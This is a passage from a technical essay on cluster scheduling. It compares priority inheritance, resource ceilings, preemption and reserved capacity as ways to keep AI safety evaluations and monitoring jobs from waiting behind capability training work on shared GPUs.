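Priority inheritance helps a waiting job only by letting the holder of the resource it needs run sooner. On an AI cluster, this can shorten an evaluation's wait by hours or not at all, depending on why the holder hasn't finished.

### Ten minutes or 21 days

Both of the following examples use invented numbers.

In the first case, an evaluation needs a checkpoint that a low-priority job is converting to another format. The conversion takes 10 minutes, but six hours of middle-priority work keeps preempting it, so the evaluation waits about six hours and 10 minutes. This is the three-job pattern from 1980. Under priority inheritance, the conversion runs at the evaluation's priority, so the middle-priority jobs can't preempt it. The wait falls to about 10 minutes, plus the time the scheduler needs to make room.

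Six hours may be too low, because a conversion that saves no partial results must restart after each eviction. This conversion needs 10 uninterrupted minutes, so it never finishes if the middle-priority work leaves only eight-minute gaps. Inheritance gives it those 10 minutes.

In the second example, an evaluation needs 64 GPUs, and a lower-priority training run with 21 days left holds all the suitable ones. Inheritance raises the run's priority, but the run already has its GPUs and no other job is slowing it down, so the evaluation still waits 21 days.

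Boosting the run could even make things worse. Kubernetes lets a job evict only jobs of lower priority. The evaluation outranks the run before the boost and may be able to evict it, but the boost makes their priorities equal, so the evaluation can no longer do so. Some schedulers rule out eviction anyway. For example, the one in *Two-Layer Evolutionary Scheduling for Machine Learning Jobs in Multi-Cluster Environments* (2026) never preempts a job running in the cluster its user chose.

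The two cases differ in where the time goes. Let *r* be the time the holder still needs to run, and *M* the time for which other jobs keep it from running. Without inheritance, the wait is *r* + *M*. Inheritance removes *M* but leaves *r*. The table adds a third invented case between the two extremes:

| What the evaluation is waiting for | *r* | *M* | Wait without inheritance | Wait with inheritance |
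|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint conversion | 10 minutes | 6 hours | 6 hours 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Data preparation | 9 hours | 6 hours | 15 hours | 9 hours |
| GPUs held by a training run | 21 days | 0 | 21 days | 21 days |

In the middle case, inheritance saves six hours, but this matters only if the evaluation can start after nine hours and still meet its deadline. Inheritance therefore helps when other work is keeping the holder from finishing something short that the oversight job needs. Even then, making room for a 10-minute conversion could stop a large training run.

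### Short jobs that evaluations depend on

Checkpoint conversion is the best real candidate for boosting. A large training run splits its model across many GPUs and saves a checkpoint in matching pieces. An evaluation usually runs on fewer GPUs, so it needs the model divided differently, which is called resharding.

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance used to do this. A separate job downloaded the checkpoint, divided it again (resharding) and uploaded the result, and the evaluation couldn't start until that job had finished. For evaluations, the job took 593 seconds on average, almost exactly the 10 minutes in the first example. ByteDance counted 19,844 cases of resharding for evaluations in six months, or about 109 a day, more than half of all the resharding on its platform.

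These figures show that the dependency is common, but not that other jobs often preempted the conversions. ByteDance later removed the separate conversion job, which is a better solution than priority inheritance. Its newer checkpoints include an index of where each piece of the model is stored, so an evaluation can load the pieces it needs directly, on any number of GPUs. A laboratory with a similar system has no conversion job to boost.

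Saving the checkpoint can also delay an evaluation. Wan and colleagues report an average of 200 seconds to save a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 GPUs to shared storage. That is short enough for inheritance, but giving the training run a higher priority for GPUs wouldn't speed up the save, because the run already has its GPUs and the data is moving through the network and the storage system. Inheritance would help only if the storage system also ranked its work by priority and put this checkpoint first.

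Boosting the holder also cannot speed up loading a model from shared storage, because no job holds the link. On a 25-gigabit link like the one at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a 500-billion-parameter model takes at least 320 seconds to load, or about 21 minutes if it shares the link equally with three other jobs.

Inheritance fits better when one job loads the model for others, as in the Shanghai laboratory's trial coordinator. If the scheduler evicts a low-priority loading job halfway through, every evaluation on that server has to wait for the job to run again. Raising the loading job's priority would let those evaluations start sooner.

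The last candidate is a grader, a model that scores another model's answers. Suppose an urgent evaluation has 6,000 answers to score, and the grader can score 600 a minute when it has its GPUs to itself. Scoring then takes 10 minutes. If the grader runs at low priority and gets only a tenth of the GPUs' time, scoring takes 100 minutes (these numbers are also invented). The evaluation's high priority doesn't help, because the delay is in the grader, which is a separate program.

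Raising a shared model's priority may not help an oversight job much if the server assigns priority by model. Strait, a model server designed by Zhao and Georgantas, orders its queues by each model's priority, regardless of who sent the request. If an evaluation and a reinforcement learning run use the same grader, raising the grader's priority also speeds up the run. The evaluation may gain very little if the run sends 99% of the requests. To favor the evaluation, the server would have to assign priority to each request instead.

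### Passing priority along a chain of services

Google does something similar in its web services, where one user's request may set off many others. *Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes four levels of "criticality". The top two are for requests whose failure would affect users, and Google expects each service to have enough capacity for all of them. The lower two are for work that is allowed to fail sometimes.

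If a service sends out requests B and C to answer request A, B and C get A's criticality by default. An overloaded server rejects the least critical requests first. Google sets criticality as close as possible to where the request begins and changes it later only in specific cases, so that a server deep in the chain uses the same ranking as the first.

A laboratory could label an urgent review in the same way. Each call the review made to a grader, investigator or search tool would then carry the review's criticality, even if that service also handled less urgent work.

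Inheritance raises the priority of the job that is blocking another, whereas Google's system labels the new requests that a job sends. If a capability workload's request is already occupying the grader, the label doesn't make that request finish sooner. The label also mainly determines which requests a server rejects, not how soon it answers the rest. Google treats criticality and speed separately. Search suggestions, for example, have to appear quickly, but Google can drop them when its servers are overloaded.

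The default priority levels could cause trouble for evaluations. Google's batch jobs normally get the second-lowest level, on the assumption that they can retry minutes or hours later. An evaluation submitted as a batch job would pass that low level to every grader call. After three failed attempts, a request returns an error to the program that sent it. Unless someone had set a higher level at the start, the evaluation could then run late and be missing scores. *Handling Traffic Spikes Through Automated Prioritized Load Shedding* (Fedorka, 2025), an abstract for a talk about a similar system at Netflix, lists whether requests have the right priority as one of the main questions to settle.

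*PAAM* (Enright, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tests a related method on accelerators using ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. A self-driving car might process its laser scans through a chain of programs that filter the data, find objects and estimate collision risk. Several of these steps may need the same GPU. The operating system and the GPU driver have no information about which chain a step belongs to, so an urgent chain can wait behind requests from all the others.

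PAAM puts a server program in front of each accelerator:

1. When a program starts, it registers with the server and states the priority of its chain.
2. The server checks whether it can accept the program without causing missed deadlines.
3. Each later request joins a queue ordered by the priority of the whole chain.
4. On GPUs that support several priority levels, the server divides the chains among those levels, and requests at a higher level can interrupt those at a lower one. Within a level, a request may have to wait for one less urgent request to finish.

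Enright and colleagues tested PAAM on a small computer with a GPU and a Google TPU, using a model of a self-driving car's software. In one setup, the longest delay in the most critical chain was 510 milliseconds with standard ROS 2, 163 milliseconds with an earlier system that used chain priorities only on ordinary processors, and 79 milliseconds with PAAM. The largest improvement in the study was from 917 to 83 milliseconds. PAAM added 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds to each request.

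OpenAI's monitoring is also a chain of several automated layers. If each layer used its own default priority, an urgent case could have to wait behind less urgent work at any step. PAAM suggests that a single priority for the whole chain could prevent this with little overhead. However, the GPU steps in one of its case studies took only 10 milliseconds each. An investigator's request that has to wait for one less urgent request to finish could wait seconds or minutes if that request is an agent's long prompt.

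### Treating a GPU as a lock

PAAM builds on earlier research that put a lock on the whole GPU so that existing scheduling theory could be used to calculate the longest wait. That research also showed that boosting can cause new delays.

Kim, Patel and colleagues (2017), in *A Server-based Approach for Predictable GPU Access with Improved Analysis*, examined a version of the ceiling protocol for computers with several processors. While a task holds the GPU, this protocol raises its priority above that of every ordinary task. In their example, a high-priority and a middle-priority task share a processor, and both are waiting for a GPU that a task on another processor is using:

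1. The GPU becomes free. The high-priority task takes it for three units of time, then returns to ordinary work on its processor. It needs only one more unit to finish.
2. The middle-priority task takes the GPU, and its priority rises above the high-priority task's.
3. The middle-priority task therefore takes the processor as well, although it mostly just waits there for the GPU.
4. The high-priority task waits three units to do its last unit of work.

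The task finishes nine units after it arrives, though it could have finished in just over six. Kim and colleagues call this "long priority inversion".

The same thing could happen on a cluster if the scheduler boosted a job too far. Suppose an evaluation due tomorrow is waiting for a conversion. If the scheduler gave the conversion top priority, the conversion could evict a live safety monitor, which is more urgent than the evaluation. Plain inheritance avoids this by raising the conversion only to the evaluation's priority.

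Kim and colleagues replaced the lock with a server that has the highest priority on the computer but needs little processor time. Tasks send it their GPU work and sleep until the result is ready, and the server handles the requests in order of priority. In a test based on software for a self-driving car, the longest response time of one task fell from 521 to 219 milliseconds. That task never used the GPU, but it had been delayed because another task kept their shared processor busy while waiting for the GPU.

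In simulations with randomly generated task sets, the server met all deadlines in up to 38% more sets than the ceiling protocol did, and in up to 27% more than another locking protocol did. But the server added about 45 microseconds of overhead, compared with 14 for the lock, and could do worse when the GPU work needed a lot of CPU processing.

The server also can't interrupt work already running on the GPU, so an urgent request may have to wait for the longest piece of GPU work that any lower-priority task can submit. In the car test, the two low-priority GPU tasks used the GPU for 19 and 38 milliseconds at a time. If one of them had used it for 21 days, the server would have helped an urgent request no more than inheritance does.

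*GCAPS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by letting urgent tasks interrupt less urgent work on the GPU. Programmers add one line of code before and after each stretch of GPU work, and a modified driver gives the GPU to the most urgent task. On a small NVIDIA computer, the longest response time of the highest-priority task was about 10 milliseconds, compared with 45 milliseconds under the driver's usual time slicing. Up to 40% more sets of tasks met their deadlines than with earlier methods. The approach did worse when tasks used the GPU only briefly, because setting up each switch between tasks could take up to a millisecond.

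Hyoseung Kim worked on all three systems. The 2017 server and PAAM order requests before they reach the accelerator, and GCAPS interrupts work that has already started. None relies mainly on boosting the holder, which suggests that boosting is a poor fit for long stretches of GPU work, even when "long" means milliseconds.

### When several jobs hold the GPUs

A cluster has many GPUs, so an urgent job may be waiting for any one of several holders to release a GPU. In *An Optimal k-Exclusion Real-Time Locking Protocol Motivated by Multi-GPU Systems*, Elliott and Anderson studied a pool of *k* GPUs in which each task needs only one.

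The simplest design is a single queue for all the GPUs, but only one holder at a time can inherit the waiting task's priority. Elliott and Anderson considered letting several holders inherit it, but several tasks would then run at one task's priority, and the usual methods for checking deadlines would no longer work. If only one holder gets the boost, the others may make no progress. In the worst case, every task ahead of the urgent one has to use the same GPU, one after another.

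Their solution gives each GPU its own short queue and puts further requests in a shared queue ordered by priority. Each holder is linked to a different task near the front of the shared queue and can inherit its priority. When the holder finishes, its linked task moves into that GPU's queue. Newly arrived tasks can't displace a linked task. With *m* ordinary processors, an urgent task waits for at most 2(⌈*m*/*k*⌉ + 1) other requests, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

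Elliott and Anderson give an example with four processors, two GPUs and 30 tasks, half of which use a GPU for 0.5 units of time. The formula gives a limit of six requests, or 3 units of waiting. They compared this with two other protocols:

| Protocol | Longest wait for tasks that use a GPU | Longest delay to other tasks | Load on the four processors, counting waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One first-come queue per GPU | 3.5 | 0 | 4.25 |
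| An earlier protocol that shares out delays | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.75 |
| Elliott and Anderson's | 3.0 | 0 | 4.00 |

Only their protocol keeps the load within the capacity of four processors. The earlier protocol has the shortest wait for GPUs, but partly because it delays tasks that never use a GPU.

The result limits the number of requests a job waits for, so the total wait still depends on how long each request lasts. Elliott and Anderson assumed that a task would hold a GPU for between tens of milliseconds and several seconds. Waiting for six requests takes three seconds if each lasts half a second, but six weeks if each lasts seven days, the longest that Meta allows a job to run.

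The proof also doesn't cover tasks that need several GPUs at once. *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols for Replicated Resources* explains that allowing such requests makes it harder to decide their order. Elliott and Anderson's protocol therefore can't be used directly for most evaluations of large models. For example, an evaluation that needs all eight GPUs in a server has to wait 30 hours if the three jobs running there have one, five and 30 hours left. Boosting those jobs doesn't help because they are already running, and finishing the first two sooner wouldn't shorten the wait.

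Monitoring can also involve waits with no clear holder, which Yodaiken warned about. Suppose a safety monitor is waiting for the next batch of transcripts, and a hundred low-priority programs take turns writing them. The scheduler could boost all hundred programs, but that would give a large amount of work the monitor's priority to speed up one batch.

### Dependencies that the scheduler has no record of

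Priority inheritance works automatically for locks because a job must request a lock from the operating system, so the system has a record of which job is waiting for which. On a cluster, the dependency between jobs may be recorded only in someone's script.

Suppose a high-priority evaluation starts on 64 GPUs and then checks a storage folder every minute until the converted checkpoint appears. The low-priority conversion job isn't running, and the scheduler doesn't boost it because no record shows that the evaluation depends on the conversion. If the wait lasts six hours, the evaluation also wastes 384 GPU-hours.

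It would be better to submit the evaluation as a job that may start only after the conversion finishes. Slurm and many other schedulers allow this, but the dependency doesn't by itself raise the conversion's priority. None of the nine factors in Slurm's standard priority calculation is the priority of the jobs waiting for a result, although one factor lets administrators add their own calculation. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads*, which reports tests on a Slurm cluster, lists the lack of "dynamic, context-aware priority adjustment" as one of two main gaps. A laboratory that wanted priority inheritance would probably have to build it.

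The chain may also cross several systems. An evaluation might wait for a conversion, which waits for a file transfer, which waits for the storage system to finish other work. The cluster's scheduler could boost the conversion, but it doesn't control the storage system. If any system in the chain ignores the boosted priority, the evaluation can still be delayed there. Systems that all use priorities may also have different numbers of priority levels. PAAM, for example, has to fit all its chains into the six levels its test GPU provides, so two chains with different priorities can end up at the same level.

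### Borrowed priority

Inheritance also gives people a reason to connect their jobs to oversight. Suppose a team has a low-priority data-generation job that takes 40 hours. The team then adds a small safety test that needs the finished data, and gets top priority for the test. Under inheritance, the whole data-generation job now runs at top priority. No laboratory seems to have reported this, but the incentive would exist wherever capability teams compete for GPUs.

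If a team makes a safety evaluation the last step of a long pipeline, every earlier step could also inherit its priority by accident, including steps that the evaluation doesn't need.

PAAM's registration step wouldn't prevent this. Each program registers its own chain's priority, and the server checks only whether the deadlines can still be met. That is reasonable in a robot whose designers control all the software, but less so on a cluster shared by competing teams. A laboratory could let only the oversight team declare that one of its jobs depends on another. It could also restrict inheritance to certain kinds of job, such as conversions and model loading, and limit how long each boost lasts.

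The time limit would have to be set carefully, because a 20-minute limit could cut off checkpoint conversions for the largest models, which may be the ones that most need evaluation. Twenty minutes is about twice ByteDance's average for converting a checkpoint for evaluation, but its conversions for resuming training on a different number of GPUs took 31 minutes on average.

Limiting the kinds of job that can inherit priority would also exclude a case that meets the rule for inheritance but might not deserve a boost. Suppose an evaluation is waiting for the next checkpoint of a training run that other jobs have preempted, and the run needs three more hours to reach it. Inheritance would give the training run, a capability workload, the evaluation's priority for those three hours, and the run might evict other evaluations in that time. The laboratory could instead evaluate the last saved checkpoint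 immediately, without boosting anything, unless it needs results for the newer one.

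## Whether ceilings set in advance can protect a pool of accelerators

Priority inheritance takes effect only once an oversight job is waiting. A ceiling takes effect earlier, when a lower-priority job is about to start, so the scheduler can refuse to start it before it takes GPUs that an evaluation may soon need. This requires specifying in advance the most GPUs that oversight could need. A laboratory can often work this out because it knows how many GPUs its largest model needs and which tests it runs on each checkpoint.

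The 1990 ceiling protocol covers locks that only one job can hold at a time, but a pool has many interchangeable GPUs. *Stack-Based Scheduling of Realtime Processes* (Baker, 1991) introduced the Stack Resource Policy, which extends ceilings to resources with several identical units.

### Baker's rule

Each job declares the largest number of units it may ever hold. It also has a fixed preemption level, and it can preempt only jobs with a lower level. The ceiling of a resource depends on how many units are free:

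ceiling = the highest level of any job whose largest claim exceeds the number of free units (zero if there is no such job)

Before a job takes any units, the scheduler checks that the job's level is above the current ceiling of every resource, and lets it start only if it is. This ensures that the free units cover the job's own largest claim, and also the largest claim of any single job that might preempt it.

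Baker proved that, on one processor, this rule prevents deadlock and limits an urgent job's wait to at most one critical section, as the 1990 protocol does. All of that waiting happens before the urgent job starts, so each job causes at most two switches between jobs, compared with up to four under the 1990 protocol. On a cluster, where a switch can mean saving one model and loading another, fewer switches would save a lot of time.

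Baker also separated preemption levels from priorities. If levels depend on the time between each job's arrival and its deadline, the scheduler can always run the job that is due first without recalculating ceilings. That would suit evaluations, because their deadlines differ from one checkpoint to the next.

### A pool of 1,000 GPUs

A hypothetical cluster has 1,000 GPUs, of which 250 are free. The largest oversight job may claim 200, and the ceiling protects only that claim.

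1. A batch job asks for 100 GPUs. The 250 free GPUs cover the oversight claim, so the scheduler starts the job, which leaves 150 free.
2. Because 150 GPUs no longer cover the claim, the ceiling rises to oversight's level.
3. Another batch job asks for 10 GPUs. The scheduler refuses it, as it would any lower-priority job, even one that needed a single GPU.
4. An evaluation arrives and needs 200 GPUs. It has to wait until running jobs release at least 50.

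The evaluation waits for at most one job. When the first batch job ends, 250 GPUs will be free, because the scheduler has started no other lower-priority job in the meantime. The wait is shorter if another job releases 50 GPUs first.

But a single job can run for weeks. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a cluster of 10,365 GPUs at Alibaba. In October 2024, 90% of the cluster's jobs finished within 6.4 hours, but 1% ran for more than 19.8 days. If the batch job in the example held its GPUs for 20 days and nothing else finished, the evaluation could wait that whole time, and the 150 free GPUs would stand idle for 72,000 GPU-hours.

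The evaluation might be able to use those 150 GPUs. *Predictable GPU Sharing in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Ali, Tong and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem inside a single GPU, where a job could wait for a fixed number of computing units even though some were idle. Its protocol adjusts each request to fit the free units, which reduced the longest blocking time by up to 50% in experiments. An evaluation that needs 600 GPU-hours, with work that divides evenly across GPUs, would take four hours on 150 GPUs instead of three on 200.

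Baker's basic rule would make even this smaller evaluation wait, because its level equals the ceiling rather than exceeding it. The same paper gives a less restrictive version, the Minimal Stack Resource Policy, which lets a job at the ceiling's level start if the free units cover its needs. This doesn't help if the model is too large for the free GPUs.

### Limiting how long a job can hold GPUs

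One way to repair the rule is to cap how long a lower-priority job may hold GPUs before it reaches a point where it can release them, even if it hasn't finished. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025) describes training runs at Google that last from days to months. When a job gets notice that it will soon be shut down, it finishes its outstanding work, saves a checkpoint and exits. An evaluation would then wait for those steps instead of the whole run.

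The cap should depend on how much delay oversight jobs can tolerate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a task's "blocking tolerance" as the longest time that lower-priority tasks can block it without making it miss its deadline. A binary search finds it by testing whether the task would still finish on time under different blocking times. The cap for a batch job would be the smallest tolerance of any oversight job it might delay.

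Suppose the evaluation takes three hours on 200 GPUs and its result is due in 24 hours, so it can be blocked for up to 21 hours. The monitoring sweep in the earlier example could be blocked for only 20 minutes. A batch job that might delay either of them could therefore block for at most 20 minutes, including the time it takes to save its work. If saving takes 200 seconds, as at ByteDance, a job that can stop only at fixed points would need those points to be no more than about 17 minutes apart. A job that can save whenever it gets notice would easily stay within the limit.

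Some evidence suggests that caps work. Duan and colleagues simulated a cluster with 2,296 GPUs to test Chronus, a scheduler that gives each job a lease and takes its GPUs back only when the lease expires. They set leases of 20 minutes for high-priority jobs and five minutes for low-priority ones. High-priority jobs waited 71 seconds on average, and 231 seconds when there were four times as many low-priority jobs. Under the team's own scheduler, GFS, which can evict low-priority jobs at any time, high-priority jobs waited about 30 seconds in both cases. They also took 11% to 12% longer to complete under Chronus than under the other schedulers, perhaps because they ran on leases too. These high-priority jobs included training and live services, so the results apply to evaluations only by analogy.

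A cap also makes the ceiling less important. On a single processor, jobs take turns, so three jobs that each block an urgent one for 20 minutes can delay it by an hour. In a pool, the three jobs run at the same time, so their 20 minutes overlap. If every lower-priority job has to give up its GPUs within 20 minutes, the evaluation can have all the GPUs it needs after 20 minutes, however many jobs were holding them. The ceiling then mainly reduces the number of jobs the scheduler has to interrupt. Meta already has a cap without a ceiling, in the two-hour rule that Kokolis and colleagues describe.

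### Keeping 200 GPUs free

The laboratory could instead make the ceiling stricter by counting the GPUs that would be free after a job started. The scheduler would refuse any lower-priority job that would leave fewer than 200 for oversight. With 250 free, it would start a job that needed 50 GPUs but not one that needed 100. GPUs that oversight was already using would count towards the 200, because otherwise the scheduler would hold back another 200 whenever an evaluation ran.

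With this rule, an evaluation within the declared claim never waits for lower-priority work. But the ceiling has become a reservation, because lower-priority jobs must share 800 GPUs, however urgent or short they are, and only oversight jobs can use the rest. A quota of 800 GPUs for all other work would have the same effect.

| Rule | Largest batch job that can start when 250 GPUs are free | Longest wait for the evaluation |
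|---|---|---|
| Baker's ceiling | 250 GPUs | The rest of one job's run, possibly weeks |
| Ceiling with a 20-minute cap | 250 GPUs | 20 minutes |
| Strict ceiling | 50 GPUs | None |

Unlike an ordinary reservation, the strict ceiling doesn't tie oversight to particular GPUs. This is useful when servers fail, but Baker's rule treats all units as interchangeable, so the free GPUs can end up scattered across servers. If they were spread over all 125 servers in the example, an evaluation that needed whole servers couldn't start. To prevent this, with eight GPUs per server, the scheduler would have to keep 25 servers empty.

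The amount of idle capacity depends on how often oversight uses its share. If it used the 200 GPUs 30% of the time (again an invented figure), an average of 140 would be idle, or 3,360 GPU-hours a day, unless the laboratory lent them to jobs it could evict. With a long queue of small batch jobs, Baker's original rule may also leave up to 199 GPUs idle without ensuring that the evaluation can start.

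### Declaring the claim in advance

Baker's proofs require every job's largest claim to be fixed and known. A laboratory that declares too little can still leave oversight jobs waiting, while declaring too much leaves GPUs idle. Incidents are especially hard to plan for, as METR found when its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in needed more model use than its limit allowed.

The safe response to this uncertainty is to assume the worst. *Priorities and Mutual Exclusion*, Baker's course notes at Florida State University, suggests setting a lock's ceiling to the system's highest priority if nobody knows how urgent its users may be, and adds that this works well enough if critical sections are short. For the pool, this would mean assuming that oversight might claim all 1,000 GPUs. Baker's rule would then let a lower-priority job start only when the whole cluster was empty, and the strict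 version would never let one start.

Forecasting can reduce the waste. GFS, the scheduler from Alibaba, decides how many GPUs to offer low-priority jobs as follows:

1. It forecasts the high-priority demand of each organisation that uses the cluster, as a range of possible values.
2. It picks a level that demand should stay below with 90% probability, and takes the highest such level over the next few hours.
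3. It adds up these peaks and subtracts the total from the cluster's capacity.
4. It regularly adjusts the result, offering fewer GPUs if it has had to evict too many low-priority jobs, and more if evictions are rare but some jobs have waited over an hour.

Alibaba had previously used each organisation's peak demand from the week before. When Duan and colleagues restored that method in their simulation, the average wait for low-priority jobs rose from just under 10 minutes to almost three hours, while high-priority jobs waited about 28 seconds either way.

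However, high-priority jobs in GFS can evict others when the forecast is too low. Under a ceiling without eviction, oversight jobs would have to wait, which gives the laboratory a reason to declare more than it needs. The forecast also has to cover a longer period. When GFS looked four hours ahead instead of one, low-priority jobs waited 52 minutes on average. A ceiling has to allow for every claim that might arrive while a newly started job holds its GPUs. If jobs can hold them for 20 days, the laboratory has to know its evaluation needs 20 days ahead, and a two-hour cap reduces that to two hours.

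Evaluation demand may also be less regular than demand at Alibaba, because evaluations depend on when checkpoints are ready and what earlier tests find. Alibaba's demand followed daily and weekly patterns, with one organisation there using 35.7% fewer GPUs at weekends.

### When many jobs run at once

Baker's rule protects only the largest claim of any single job, which is enough on one processor because the most urgent job can run first and release its resources. On a cluster, several oversight jobs may need GPUs at the same time. Suppose an evaluation may claim 200 GPUs and a surge in monitoring may claim 150. With 250 free, the scheduler can start the evaluation, which leaves 50. A surge that then arrives has to wait for the evaluation, even if it has higher priority. To protect both, the laboratory would have to declare a joint claim of 350.

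Baker left the use of these ideas on several processors to later research. *Towards Predictable Real-Time Performance on Multi-Core Platforms* (2016) describes one result, the Multiprocessor Stack Resource Policy, for computers where each processor schedules its own jobs by deadline. A job that needs a resource in use on another processor keeps its own processor and checks repeatedly until the resource is free. *LEFT-RS* (2025) notes that other jobs can't preempt it while it waits. This makes sense for waits of a few microseconds, but on a cluster an evaluation could hold 64 idle GPUs for days while it waited for more.

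The Multiprocessor Resource Sharing Protocol avoids some of this waste by letting the job that holds a resource run on the processor of a job waiting for it, much as in Brandenburg and Bastoni's proposal for Linux. A training run that already has all its GPUs would gain little from access to another job's processor.

These protocols limit the wait, but it can generally still last longer than one critical section. Ali and colleagues explain that earlier work proved the worst-case wait for a lock must grow with the number of processors under a common method of analysis. Brandenburg gives an example with eight processors in which a job may hold a lock for 20 microseconds. If requests for the lock queue in order of arrival, the worst-case delay on every processor is at least 160 microseconds. In 2019, Brandenburg found no widely accepted standard protocol for multiple processors, and most of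 the research dealt with resources that only one job can use at a time.

A protocol that Rhee and Martin proposed in 1995, which Brandenburg also describes, is closer to gang scheduling. A job requests every resource it might need and starts only once it has them all. If a more urgent job requests one of those resources while the first job is still waiting to start, the first job gives it up. On a cluster, this would stop a training run that is still waiting for GPUs from holding ones that a more urgent evaluation could use. Once the run had started, it would keep its GPUs despite such requests, because the protocol assumes that a job that has started will soon finish.

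That assumption would make oversight depend on the teams it competes with. Brandenburg points out that if a critical task's guarantee relies on how long a less critical task holds a resource, the guarantee implicitly depends on that figure being correct. On a cluster, the figure would often come from the team running the job, and the declared run times at Princeton suggest that it would often be wrong. A scheduler that relied on a cap would therefore have to enforce it by stopping jobs that overran. Under a strict ceiling, a batch job that overran would not delay oversight at all.

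## Preemption, reserved capacity and gating as alternatives

When an evaluation is waiting for GPUs held by a training run with 21 days left, preemption can take the GPUs away from the run, which priority inheritance can't do. A laboratory can also set GPUs aside for oversight, as a strict ceiling does, or let oversight run late and make capability work wait for it. All three use up GPU time, and which uses the least depends largely on how often oversight needs GPUs that other jobs are using.

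### How a scheduler evicts a job

Slurm doesn't evict anything until an administrator turns preemption on. SchedMD's *Preemption*, from the company that develops Slurm, explains what happens then. Suppose an urgent evaluation can't find enough free GPUs:

1. Slurm lists the running jobs that the evaluation may evict. Depending on the settings, small or recently started jobs can come first.
2. It simulates removing these jobs one at a time until the evaluation fits.
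3. It reorders the list and repeats the simulation, to avoid unnecessary evictions. If an eight-server evaluation would fit after Slurm removed jobs on two, four and eight servers, Slurm evicts only the eight-server job.
4. It warns the chosen jobs and gives them a grace period, which is zero by default.
5. It cancels the jobs, returns them to the queue or suspends them.

In Slurm, a job's right to evict other jobs comes from its service class or the tier of its partition, not from the priority that Slurm calculates from nine factors. A partition is a named group of servers with its own queue. All partitions start in the same tier, and jobs in equal tiers can't evict one another. A laboratory could therefore move an evaluation to the top of the queue and still have it wait for running jobs to finish.

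Suspending a job avoids losing its work, but SchedMD warns that suspended jobs keep their memory. A suspended training run would normally leave its model in the GPUs' memory as well, so a large evaluation might not fit beside it. The run would then have to save its state and exit.

### Why taking eight GPUs can stop 2,048

The GPUs in a large training run depend on one another's results, so if the scheduler takes away one server with eight GPUs, the others wait for data that never arrives. Eventually the software times out, and the whole run has to restart from its last checkpoint.

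Suppose a run on 2,048 GPUs loses 15 minutes of work and takes another 10 minutes to restart (all figures here are illustrative). The interruption wastes 2,048 × 25/60, or about 853 GPU-hours. The evaluation needs eight GPUs for three hours, or only 24 GPU-hours.

The wait before the restart could waste even more GPU time. If the run needs all 2,048 GPUs and the cluster has no spare server, it can't resume until the evaluation finishes. The other 2,040 GPUs would be idle for three hours, wasting another 6,120 GPU-hours unless smaller jobs can use them. Evicting eight one-GPU jobs that each lose 25 minutes would waste 3.3 GPU-hours.

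Schedulers therefore have rules for choosing which jobs to evict. Kueue's *Preemption* describes starting with jobs from queues that are borrowing quota, then favouring the lowest-priority and most recently admitted jobs. Kueue then rechecks its list and removes any job it doesn't need to evict. Slurm can be more wasteful when it evicts jobs during backfill. It reserves all their servers for the new job until that scheduling cycle ends, even if the new job needs only one GPU. Other waiting jobs can't use the leftover servers in that cycle, so Slurm may evict more work than necessary.

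### Giving the run time to save

A warning reduces the loss if the run has time to save a checkpoint. ByteDance needed an average of 200 seconds to save a large model from 4,096 GPUs. If the run in the example took as long, it would lose those 200 seconds and the 10-minute restart, or about 455 GPU-hours instead of 853. Kubernetes' default grace period of 30 seconds would be too short.

According to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy*, its cluster gives a job a five-minute warning before killing it and returning it to the queue. When the job restarts, its script runs from the beginning, so it loses all its progress unless its owner has written code to save a checkpoint and resume from it. Google Cloud's *Optimize GKE AI/ML workload prioritization* includes a sample low-priority job with 30,000 training steps and checkpointing turned off. Those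 settings are fine for a demonstration, but a real job that used them could lose days of work.

The Chicago cluster also limits how long a job can avoid eviction. Ordinary jobs become eligible for eviction after five minutes. Users can choose a protected class of job that nobody can evict, but each user may run only one such job, for at most two hours. Hands-on sessions, which can evict ordinary jobs, end after four hours. A laboratory could likewise require any job exempt from eviction to be short, so that an evaluation would wait at most hours rather than weeks.

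### Continuing on fewer GPUs

Preemption would disrupt training less if a run could shrink instead of stopping. Large runs often train several copies of the model in parallel on different data. If the 2,048 GPUs hold 32 copies on 64 GPUs each (again illustrative), the run could drop one copy, free its GPUs for the evaluation and continue at about 97% of its speed. Over three hours, the run would lose 192 GPU-hours of training, plus the time needed to reorganise it.

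That reorganisation can be slow. At ByteDance, converting a checkpoint for training on a different number of GPUs used to take 31 minutes on average. If the remaining 1,984 GPUs were idle for that long, the run would lose about 1,025 GPU-hours, more than it lost in the original interruption. Dropping a whole copy may avoid the conversion, but only if the remaining GPUs still hold everything the run needs.

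### When preemption removes the evaluation

Preemption helps the higher-priority job, which may not be the evaluation. The AWS guide *Task governance for model deployment on HyperPod* gives a sample policy in which live inference has priority 100, training 75 and evaluation 50. In its example, a team using 10 GPUs for inference and 10 for evaluation suddenly needs five more for inference. The guide recommends evicting some of the team's evaluations rather than borrowing idle GPUs from another team, which could take them back at any time.

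If a laboratory copied AWS's policy and labelled its safety tests "evaluation", those tests would be preempted first, though AWS doesn't say that the evaluation jobs in its policy are safety evaluations.

Hardware failures can also lead to preemption. Google Cloud describes Hotswap, which moves a job to a spare server when its own server fails. If no spare is available, Hotswap can evict a lower-priority job to make room. Where training ranks above evaluation, a server failure in a training run could therefore stop an evaluation on a working server.

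### Setting GPUs aside

A reservation avoids these evictions but wastes GPU time when oversight doesn't need it. If a laboratory reserves 64 GPUs for oversight and they are idle half the time, it wastes 64 × 24 × 0.5 = 768 GPU-hours a day, slightly less than evicting the 2,048-GPU run once would waste. The reservation therefore wastes less if oversight would otherwise evict that run more than nine times in ten days. If oversight could instead evict eight one-GPU jobs in each round, the reservation would waste less only above about 230 rounds a day.

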